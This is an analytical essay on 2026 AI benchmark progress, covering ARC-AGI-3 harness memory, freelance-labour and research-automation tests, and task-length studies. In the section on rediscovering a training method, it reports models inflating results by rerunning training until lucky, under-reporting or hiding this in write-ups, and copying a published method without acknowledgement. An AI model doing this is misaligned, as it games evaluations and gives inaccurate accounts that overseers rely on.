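Smaller systems improved too. Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with 72.56%, as Faisal reports, although nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. Entries had to run offline on one graphics processor within nine hours, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026).

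By June, Tufa Labs had entered a system that used an open model with 27 billion parameters. It stored the game as Python variables and wrote code to examine the board, choose an action and check the result. ARC Prize reports that hand-designed tools made the system worse, and that the team credited its gains to image input and better base models.

An early sign of this progress came in August 2025, when a small specialised network from Tufa Labs scored 12.58% on three hidden games in a trial competition by learning which actions were likely to change the picture. Seven months later, the best language models still scored below 1%, although on a larger and probably harder set of games.

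### What the models could not remember

On 29 July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of Sol's low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.

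The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each picture takes at least 64 × 64 = 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most about 42 pictures at a time, even though a game can take hundreds of actions.

OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning from turn to turn and replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that has grown too long and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

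Forgetting may partly explain the three errors, since a player who forgets why it made a move will find it hard to learn from a win or to connect two discoveries. But memory can't have been the only problem. Sol often understood the games in the official harness, and even with both settings on, it scored well below the average person's estimated 48%.

### Which harness measures the model?

OpenAI argued that no benchmark tests a model in isolation. It trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and its products keep that reasoning, so a test that deletes the reasoning measures a setup few customers would choose.

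ARC Prize wanted to give every company's model the same simple harness so that scores could be compared. It also worried that a harness could contain its designers' solutions. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness using three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but on a different one the model scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that success with a purpose-built harness does not necessarily carry over to new games.

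Chollet, replying to OpenAI, rejected harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He acknowledged that different settings make companies harder to compare, but thought this acceptable if ARC Prize reported the settings and costs clearly. ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses.

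The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing AI with people. It contains no advice about the games, and human testers also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The standard harness partly tests how well a model writes notes to itself, which is a useful skill but not what the benchmark was built to measure.

Models had achieved perfect or near-perfect scores with purpose-built harnesses before Astra came out. In July, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. It reached 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

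These results suggest that mid-2026 models could score far higher with better elicitation than they did officially. But Zeng and colleagues' 99% comes from the public games, on which a program released by ARC Prize scores 100% by replaying human moves.

### How Astra played

ARC Prize found that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact symbolic model, writing the mechanics as logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to track the game and plan moves. For cd82, such notes might record which way the container faces, how each key changes that, and which part of the picture a dip would paint. Astra could then test a plan in its notes before acting. Zeng and colleagues had used a harness to force models to work this way, but Astra did so without one.

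Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In the standard harness, the test cost $26,098 at the highest reasoning effort, compared with $48,090 at medium effort, because more reasoning produced better plans that needed fewer turns. With the Provider Adapter, the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize had paid its human testers less than $20 per game.

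### How much of the jump came from memory

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Constantin reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than at full effort in the standard harness. Keeping its earlier work helped Astra more than extra thinking on each turn.

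But the headline goes too far. The commenter intenex quoted a note on the scorecard estimating that Sol would have scored roughly 30% in OpenAI's harness. With that estimate, the total gain of 92 points can be divided in two ways:

- **Change the harness first.** Sol goes from 7.8% to about 30%, a gain of 22 points from memory. Replacing Sol with Astra adds the other 70.
- **Change the model first.** The score goes from 7.8% to 62.7%, a gain of 55 points from the better model. The new harness adds the other 37.

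Memory settings therefore account for about a quarter to two fifths of the gain, and the better model accounts for the rest. The range is wide because each change helps more when the other is already in place. The 30% figure is also a rough estimate.

The scoring formula also made the jump look steeper. A player who needs five times the baseline number of actions scores 4% on a level. Halving the number of actions raises the score to 16%, and halving it again raises it to 64%. Steady gains in efficiency can therefore look like a sudden leap, as steady gains in reading large grids may have on ARC-AGI-1. But efficiency explains only part of the improvement, because the early models failed to finish most levels.

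### What the second fast closing adds

Language models took about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1 and little more than one on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, their scores rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in just over five months, even though the new version had removed the worked examples that let a solver check a rule before answering. The models had to gather their own evidence and guess the goal, which brings the test closer to real work in unfamiliar surroundings.

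The result also shows how quickly expert judgements can go out of date. In April, *ARC-AGI-3* described reasoning models as tied to the fields they had trained on, with limited ability to handle new ones. In September, ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" but did not consider it artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize noted that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

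Outsiders do not know how much Astra had been trained on similar games. A developer could have a model invent thousands of them, play them and learn from its wins. Each game reports when the player completes a level, so a program can supply the reward, and games this simple run very fast. *ARC-AGI-3* warned about this kind of training, which could raise scores even on hidden tasks, as with ARC-AGI-2.

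Some evidence suggests that the skill is broader. OpenAI reports that Sol, Astra's predecessor, finished Pokémon FireRed and won a run of Slay the Spire 2, a game that came out after Sol's training data ended. Astra also earned its near-perfect score on hidden games that ARC Prize designed to differ from the public ones. Neither fact rules out heavy practice on invented games. Testing Astra on interactive tasks that look nothing like ARC's coloured grids but still hide their rules and goals would be a better check.

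## Weak spots that outlasted the first reasoning models

By the end of 2025, AI systems had reached a gold-medal score at the IMO. But they could complete almost no freelance jobs to a client's standard, were clumsy with ordinary computer programs, and often gave a false answer when they lacked the correct one. During 2026, some of these weak spots closed or narrowed quickly, while others hardly changed. Comparing them helps explain why the weak spots in competition mathematics and ARC closed so fast.

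### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI systems can do paid freelance jobs from start to finish. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real projects by Upwork freelancers, including 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements and web apps. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Human judges compare the AI system's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work. The score is the share of projects on which that work is at least as good as the professional's.

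The best system scored 2.5% when the test came out in October 2025, according to *Remote Labor Index* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice GPT-6 Astra's score (Hinchcliffe, *The Looming Labor Cliff*, 2026). Out of 240 projects, that is a rise from about 6 acceptable results to about 99 in just over a year.

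The score doubled about every three months over all twelve months. The rise looks sudden because the score gained 13 percentage points in the first eight months and almost 26 in the next four. Extending the trend from July would have predicted about 40% for November. The doubling must soon end, because a score of 41% can double only once more before it nears 100%.

Some of the early gain came from a better setup for running the models. For the July results, the Center gave each model a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that criticised drafts as a demanding client would. It also set a budget of $150 per project for Fable 5, which costs more per token, and $50 for the other models.

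How long a job takes a person is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. In coding, models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline across freelance projects. Models took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

Human judging is expensive, so the Center tried replacing the judges with an AI agent that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the work. It set the agent's threshold to match human verdicts on four earlier models, then tested the agent on two new ones. The agent accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. The agent still ranked the models almost correctly. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of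 a bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. A judge can only catch this by opening the 3D model in specialized software, which AI agents are poor at using.

### Trick questions, computers and robots

SimpleBench asks common-sense questions with a catch, such as how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan after a few minutes. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) reports that advanced high-school students score about 75% and that o1 scored about half that, although it could do graduate-level mathematics. By March 2026, the best models had roughly matched the students, after a year and a half of fairly steady progress rather than an abrupt jump. They had still not saturated the test that summer.

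Models also became much better at operating a computer through its screen, roughly doubling their test scores in the six months to March 2026. However, Kirgis found them so slow that most people would still rather do the task themselves. By late 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest pass rate, 45.9%, on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 long professional tasks. Its average score with partial credit was 77.4%.

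Epoch AI found a similar gap between partial and complete success when it tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the grading criteria on average. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models the next month, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A score that counts only fully acceptable work can stay low for a long time while models get more of each task right, and then rise quickly.

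General language models have also started to control robots. Hinchcliffe, citing Anthropic's figures, reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and GPT-6 Astra 29.8% on RoboDojo Sim, a simulated test with two robot arms. Anthropic ran both models itself, in its own configuration. Simulated arms are also easier to control than real ones, which slip and wear out, so the result shows fast progress on only part of the problem.

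### False answers, long texts and lasting lessons

The AA-Omniscience benchmark asks factual questions and lets the model decline to answer. Its hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals to answer)

Kirgis reports that this rate was still high in March 2026 and tended to be higher for more capable models. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2, and training models to reason seemed to make the problem worse.

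But a model with a higher rate can make fewer false statements, because the rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model doesn't get right. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 30. Its rate is 30/60, or 50%. If a better model gets 70 right, 20 wrong and declines 10, its rate is 20/30, or 67%, although it makes a third fewer false statements.

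Models did get better at a related skill, judging how likely their answers are to be right. Kirgis and colleagues at Princeton asked models how confident they were in their answers to a web-search test. Older models were overconfident at every confidence level, while GPT-5.4 and recent Claude models were never consistently overconfident. GPT-5.4 was underconfident instead, and was right about 75% of the time when it gave its confidence as 25%. Kirgis suspects that OpenAI overcorrected.

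Long documents were another weak spot. GPT-5.4 found 97.3% of the details it was asked for in short texts but only 36.6% in texts of about half a million to a million tokens. Claude models did much better, so the weakness was partly specific to OpenAI's models.

Models also learned little from one session to the next. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complex board game 30 times and could write down lessons for later games. None improved. On ARC-AGI-3, keeping earlier reasoning helped greatly within a single game, but that does not show that models can carry lessons between games.

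In simple vision, leading systems still struggled to count objects in an image and to reason about physical space, according to the February edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Gains in robot control and in ARC-AGI-3 since then suggest some improvement in spatial reasoning, but they don't measure how well models count.

### Rediscovering a training method

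AI research matters more than most weak spots, because an AI system that could do it might help to remove the others. Much of the earlier evidence came from tasks in which an agent improves a given number, such as the speed of a training run. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a test of whether agents could also find a new method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked two models to invent a way of improving a language model after pretraining. The human benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access, and each could use 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time.

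If b is the baseline score, a the agent's and h the score with SDPO, the result was

share of the human gain = (a − b) / (h − b)

GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and part of the gain came from steps the task's rules did not allow. Epoch AI lowered the figure to 15% after correcting for both, and even the remaining gain seemed to come from copying existing methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

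Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. The best of ten runs of a useless method will on average score about one and a half standard deviations above the mean by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned this only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention it at all. Epoch AI's staff had to check every result themselves, which would remove much of the benefit of delegating research to AI.

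Epoch AI also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra scored highest, with a partial copy of SDPO that it did not acknowledge. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither model matched the paper's result, and Fable 5 did not match it either when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. These models did not have to come up with the idea themselves, so they must also have had trouble implementing it.

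The test covers a single human discovery, and a published method is one that worked. Many human researchers given the same baseline and budget would also have found nothing as good as SDPO, so the test compares the models with a notable success rather than with an average researcher's results. Fable 5's score may also be too low, because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in advanced AI research, according to Kirgis and colleagues.

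### Six days on an unpublished question

Kirgis and colleagues had an AI agent attempt the same question as an unpublished study, and the researchers who did the study judged the attempt. Because the study is unpublished, the agent can't find the answer online or in its training data, and the judges have spent months on the problem.

They chose two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and whether people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own computation, further credit for experiments and full access to the web. It ran in OpenClaw, an open-source harness, and could have other AI systems review its drafts.

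The authors scored the papers as they would conference submissions, on a scale from 1 to 6. The paper on personas got 2 and the one on tables got 1, both clear rejections. They found the data and experiments poorly chosen, the conclusions unsupported and the writing hard to follow. In the paper on tables, the agent tried a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed.

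The agents' technical skill was not the problem. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help, although most of the 12 collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to hit errors they could not resolve. The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

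The problems were mostly errors of judgement. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other agent had rejected six approaches after 14 hours, based on small experiments, and did not try a new one in the remaining 110 hours. Both used less than half of their computation budget. They also forgot instructions as the days passed, and their final papers exceeded the page limit.

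The AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts later found. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI reviewer could in principle supply the reward for reinforcement learning on research. But both papers were bad, so the experiment could not show whether the reviewer recognises good work or rejects everything.

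Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on the second paper with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the earlier failure. Sol used up its whole budget in just over two days, before properly testing its best idea, and again produced no new contribution. It did find a realistic dataset, whereas Opus had relied mainly on artificial ones.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges knew that an AI system had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and this doubt could have influenced the study's design. The low scores are still convincing because the reviewers' complaints were basic and the AI reviewers had raised many of them too.

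Unlike Epoch AI, they found no serious misreporting. The agents began with ambitious claims but dropped them when the evidence did not support them. The agents' goals may explain the difference. Epoch AI asked for a higher score, which an agent can get by repeating runs until it gets lucky, while the agents in this study faced a critical reviewer and had little reason to exaggerate.

### Research with a score, and research with proofs

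Other 2026 tests suggest that AI research was improving, but slowly. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, describe 45 tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model run faster, that agents work on with up to 12 hours on an advanced graphics processor. Each task comes with a working baseline and a script for checking progress. The score is the share of the gap between the baseline and the theoretical best that the agent closes on a hidden test. If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent's version solves 74%, the score is

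(74 − 11) / (100 − 11) ≈ 71%

GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average, 29.7%, compared with 24.9% for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. No model averaged more than 6.2% on tasks about pretraining. These percentages don't represent a share of human ability, because on some tasks nobody could reach the theoretical best. The agents stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and looked for shortcuts, all of which are familiar faults. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a similar test from November, in which five models fell short of the target on 25 machine-learning research problems.

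Theoretical research went much better. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University gave groups of coding agents a topic, access to the literature and an instruction to make useful progress and not stop, but no scientific ideas. They report that within weeks the agents produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and a computer had verified some of the proofs.

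Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a full review would take them months, so they do not know how much of the work is correct or new. They describe much of it as the incremental progress that makes up most scientists' output, which is a lower standard than a NeurIPS paper has to meet. Even so, their agents kept working for weeks, while those of Kirgis and colleagues stopped early. The instruction not to stop may have helped, and so may the subject, because a computer can check a proof or calculation immediately, whereas judging whether an experiment was worth running takes good taste.

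It is also unclear how much the failures slow AI progress. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study by Kirgis and colleagues, calls open-ended research an unresolved bottleneck but leaves open whether faster progress depends on it. AI companies may be able to make a lot of progress by having agents improve well-defined metrics while people choose the questions.

### Two conditions for automating a field

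In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) proposed a general rule for what reasoning models can learn. A kind of task is "reliably automatable", with no new science, if it meets two conditions:

1. The base model has enough knowledge of the subject.
2. The task provides feedback that can be checked.

Competition mathematics meets both conditions. Besides results on ARC-AGI-2 and the IMO, ARC Prize cited a perfect AI score on the 2025 ICPC problems. The ICPC is a programming contest, so a computer can test the solutions.

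The table compares the second condition with what happened to eight weak spots. Where an earlier score is missing, the test is new.

| Weak spot | Earlier result | Latest result | Can a program check success? | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trick questions (SimpleBench) | half the human score (o1, 2024) | about the human score (March 2026) | Yes | Closed gradually |
| Long computer tasks (Agents' Last Exam) | – | 45.9% (late 2026) | Yes | Fast on similar tests, not closed |
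| Simulated robot arms (RoboDojo Sim) | 29.8% (GPT-6 Astra) | 64.9% (November 2026) | Yes | Fast |
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) | No | Fast, not closed |
| False answers (AA-Omniscience) | high | still high (March 2026) | Yes | Little or none |
| Learning between sessions (board game) | – | no gain over 30 games (2026) | Yes | Not closed |
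| AI development tasks (RSI Bench) | 24.9% (GPT-6 Astra) | 29.7% (December 2026) | Yes, but slowly | Slow |
| Open-ended research papers | – | 1 and 2 out of 6 (mid-2026) | No | Not closed |

Trick questions, computer tasks, simulated robots and the failure on research papers all fit the rule well. Freelance work is harder to explain, because the score rose about sixteenfold even though no program can judge the work reliably. ARC Prize said only that the two conditions are enough, not that both are necessary, so this does not refute it. But it does mean that the lack of an automatic check gives little reason to expect a weak spot to last.

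There are several ways to train a model on tasks that lack a reliable check. Much of a freelance project consists of steps that a program can test, such as whether code runs or a file has the right dimensions, and a model can practise those separately. An unreliable judge may also be useful in training. GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek's reasoning models, compares attempts at the same task, so a judge that is too generous to all of them by the same amount does no harm. But the judge must still rank the attempts correctly. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge ranked whole models well, but a model trained with a judge that can be fooled by fake pictures would learn to make them.

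False answers are a problem for the rule in the other direction. A program can compare a factual answer with the truth, but the usual reward encourages guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs c points. Then a model that is right with probability p gains from answering only if

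p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and if the penalty is 3, when it is more than 75% sure. Checkable feedback is therefore not enough unless developers also reward the behaviour they want. This weak spot may last mainly because they have rewarded correct answers more than admitting ignorance.

AI development tasks meet both conditions in principle, since models have learned the research literature and a script can measure each result. But the feedback is slow. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts at problems that a program could check almost instantly. Testing a new way of pretraining a model means training one, and an agent with 12 hours of processor time can do that only a few times. The second condition would be better if it also required feedback to be quick and require little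 compute.

The first condition is vaguer because nobody has said how much knowledge is enough, so it is easy to conclude after a failure that the model had too little. ARC Prize added that gathering knowledge and building automatic checks is expensive, and that many tasks were not yet worth the cost. That is probably true, but it makes the rule hard to disprove, because any weak spot that persists may be one that nobody has paid to fix. The rule has been a fairly good guide to where fast progress is possible, but it is less useful for identifying weak spots that will last.

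### Whether training on mathematics helps elsewhere

Weak spots without a cheap check could still close if skills learned in mathematics carry over to them. Huan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They compared more than 20 open reasoning models with the models they were built from, on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks such as science questions and coding, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. To measure transfer, they divided the relative gain in another field by the relative gain in mathematics:

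transfer (%) = 100 × (relative gain elsewhere / relative gain in mathematics)

If a model's mathematics score rises from 40% to 60% (a relative gain of 50%) and its science score rises from 50% to 55% (a relative gain of 10%), its transfer is 10% divided by 50%, or 20%. A negative value means the model got worse in the other field.

Most of the models that had improved in mathematics did not carry the gain over to other fields. The models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics, some by reinforcement learning and some by imitating worked solutions. The copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other fields, while those trained by imitation often lost general abilities. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning adjusts answers the model already produces, while imitation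 trains it to write like another model, which changes far more of its behaviour.

Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied transfer between more fields in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They collected 92,000 problems with checkable answers in mathematics, coding, science, logic, simulation and reasoning about tables. Models improved at mathematics, coding and science even when trained on other fields, but they needed practice in the field itself to make real progress in logic, simulation or tables. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, which covers the first three subjects far more thoroughly. Training on all six fields produced models with 7 and 32 billion parameters that beat the best comparable open models by 7.9% and 6.7% on a set of 17 tests.

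This fits ARC Prize's first condition and the evidence that reinforcement learning often brings out abilities a model already has. Large gains in mathematics can improve related skills that the model learned in pretraining, but they are less likely to produce skills that were scarce in pretraining. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) applied this by training models first on mathematics and then on a mixture of fields, and found that both stages were necessary for the full gain.

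These experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and larger models may transfer more. A trial by Kirgis and colleagues offers a rough check on a leading model from 2026, Claude Opus 4.8. Before their main experiment, they gave it the same two research questions with its reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, it reviewed the literature more thoroughly, wrote better and kept working until closer to the deadline. It still settled on weak ideas too early and failed to start again when they did not work. The comparison covers only two questions and tests the use of reasoning, not the effect of training on mathematics. But it suggests that longer reasoning improved the parts of research the model could already do and did little for its judgement about what to try next.

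## Sudden jumps or a steady rise across many tasks

Competition mathematics and ARC became famous partly because AI scores on them jumped, so they can't show how AI skills usually improve. Showing that requires a broad sample of tasks that nobody chose for their dramatic results. The largest such study found a steady rise across thousands of office tasks. Tests of long software tasks suggest that AI moves from failure to success faster there, though over years rather than days.

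### Thousands of ordinary work tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a 2026 study by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at the MIT FutureTech group, took its tasks from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what workers do in each occupation. GPT-4 picked out 11,768 of the 18,786 tasks as ones on which a language model could save a worker at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote short, self-contained assignments based on these tasks. The July 2026 version covers 12,078 assignments from 6,648 tasks, and the typical assignment would take a person just under three hours.

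Five language models, drawn from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each assignment in up to 700 words. A person with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9. A 7 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits as minimally sufficient, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better than an average worker's. Across 60,845 ratings, 60% of answers got at least a 7, about 50% at least an 8, and 27% a 9.

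To tell a surge from a broad rise, Mertens and colleagues looked at how success falls as tasks get longer. If p is the chance of success and T the time a person would need, they fitted

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β log₁₀ T

The left side is the log-odds, which is 0 when success and failure are equally likely. If β is strongly negative, a model nearly always succeeds on short tasks and nearly always fails on long ones, with a narrow band in between. As models improve, the band moves towards longer tasks, and the tasks it passes go quickly from failure to success. Mertens and colleagues call this a crashing wave. If β is close to zero, a better model does somewhat better on tasks of every length, which they call a rising tide.

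The estimated effect of task length, β, is −0.27, so making a task ten times as long lowers the success rate only from 60% to about 53%. Length made no clear difference in half of the 22 job families. Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

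If that pace continues, models will give a minimally sufficient answer to most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030, and match an average worker 85% to 96% of the time. Mertens and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound, because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may slow.

### What the MIT study could have missed

Each assignment supplied all the necessary information and asked only for text, so the models did not have to open files, use software or consult colleagues. In Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens warns against reading the success rates as the share of tasks that companies could automate today. On the Remote Labor Index, which requires finished files, the best system still failed on more than half of the projects in November 2026.

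A blog post about an earlier version of the study, *Rising Tides May Not Lift All Boats*, objects that "minimally sufficient" is a low standard. Someone may still have to check every line of a legal brief rated 7, which would use up the time saved. The post also suggests that raters got tired or more generous on long assignments, though its author, a self-described layperson who drafted it with AI help, had no data to test this. Lenient grading of long tasks would flatten the curve, and the flat curve is the study's main result.

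An average can also hide jumps. Suppose each of 100 tasks goes from certain failure to certain success in a single day, and those days are spread evenly over ten years. The average success rate would rise steadily by 10 percentage points a year, close to the 7.9 to 10 points that Mertens and colleagues found. They also found that newer models had improved by similar amounts in most job families, which counts against a surge in one line of work. But with only five answers per assignment, they could not track a single task over time. Their results are good evidence that AI did not master large groups of text tasks all at once, but weak evidence about any particular skill.

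### METR's measure of task length

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) uses the same kind of curve but looks much more like a crashing wave. METR timed skilled people on software and reasoning tasks, then had AI agents attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the point where its fitted curve crosses 50%. The log-odds are zero there, so

log₁₀(time horizon) = −α / β

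In March 2025 the best models almost always succeeded on tasks that take people less than 4 minutes, but less than 10% of the time on those that take more than about 4 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about 50 minutes.

Those figures give a rough idea of how fast a single task can go from failure to success. If "almost always" means 95%, the log-odds fall from 2.9 to −2.2 as tasks get 60 times longer. Since log₁₀ 60 is 1.78, β is about −2.9. Raising the success rate on a given task from 10% to 90% takes a gain of 4.4 in log-odds, so the horizon must grow by a factor of

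10^(4.4 / 2.9) ≈ 33

or about five doublings. At the long-run pace of seven months per doubling, that takes almost three years. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5*, put the doubling time in 2025 at about 135 days, which shortens the climb to 22 months. At the pace of the MIT study, about 0.36 in log-odds a year, it would take 12 years. METR's measure therefore implies a much faster swing than the MIT study does, but still not an overnight one.

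Time horizons did not reach 8 hours by August 2025, though Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that they might, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. He judged that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

A bigger step seemed to come in early 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. In January her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and by March she considered that much too low. But METR had few tasks long enough to test such models, and its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the data are consistent with either a large jump or almost none.

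The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor also does not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improves steadily will seem to jump when its time horizon passes through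 the 2-to-30-minute range.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

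Horizons also seem to be much shorter in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections of METR's measure with data OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the projected lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

### Why the two studies differ

Mertens and colleagues applied their method to METR's data and got a β of −1.08, four times as steep as the slope from their own data. The −2.9 calculated above is steeper still, probably because it describes the best models of one period, while combining strong and weak models flattens the curve.

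They tested two simple explanations for the gap. One is that METR's tasks include some that take only seconds, but leaving out the shortest ones still gave −0.99. The other is that workers misjudged how long the office tasks take, which would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap.

The kind of task is a better explanation. METR's tasks mostly have a definite solution, such as finding a subtle bug, and one mistake can ruin the result. In the model that Mertens and colleagues propose, β depends on how quickly the number of such critical steps grows with the length of a task. A long programming job usually has more of them than a short one. A report may take a week because there is a lot to read and write, but one weak paragraph does not make it useless. If this is right, weak spots should close faster in tasks that require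 long chains of dependent steps than in tasks where a mediocre answer is still useful.

### How scoring can create a jump

Tasks with many steps can also make steady improvement look sudden. If a model gets each of ten independent steps right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of correct steps | Chance of a correct answer |
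|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.0 | 11% |
| 85% | 8.5 | 20% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 97% | 9.7 | 74% |

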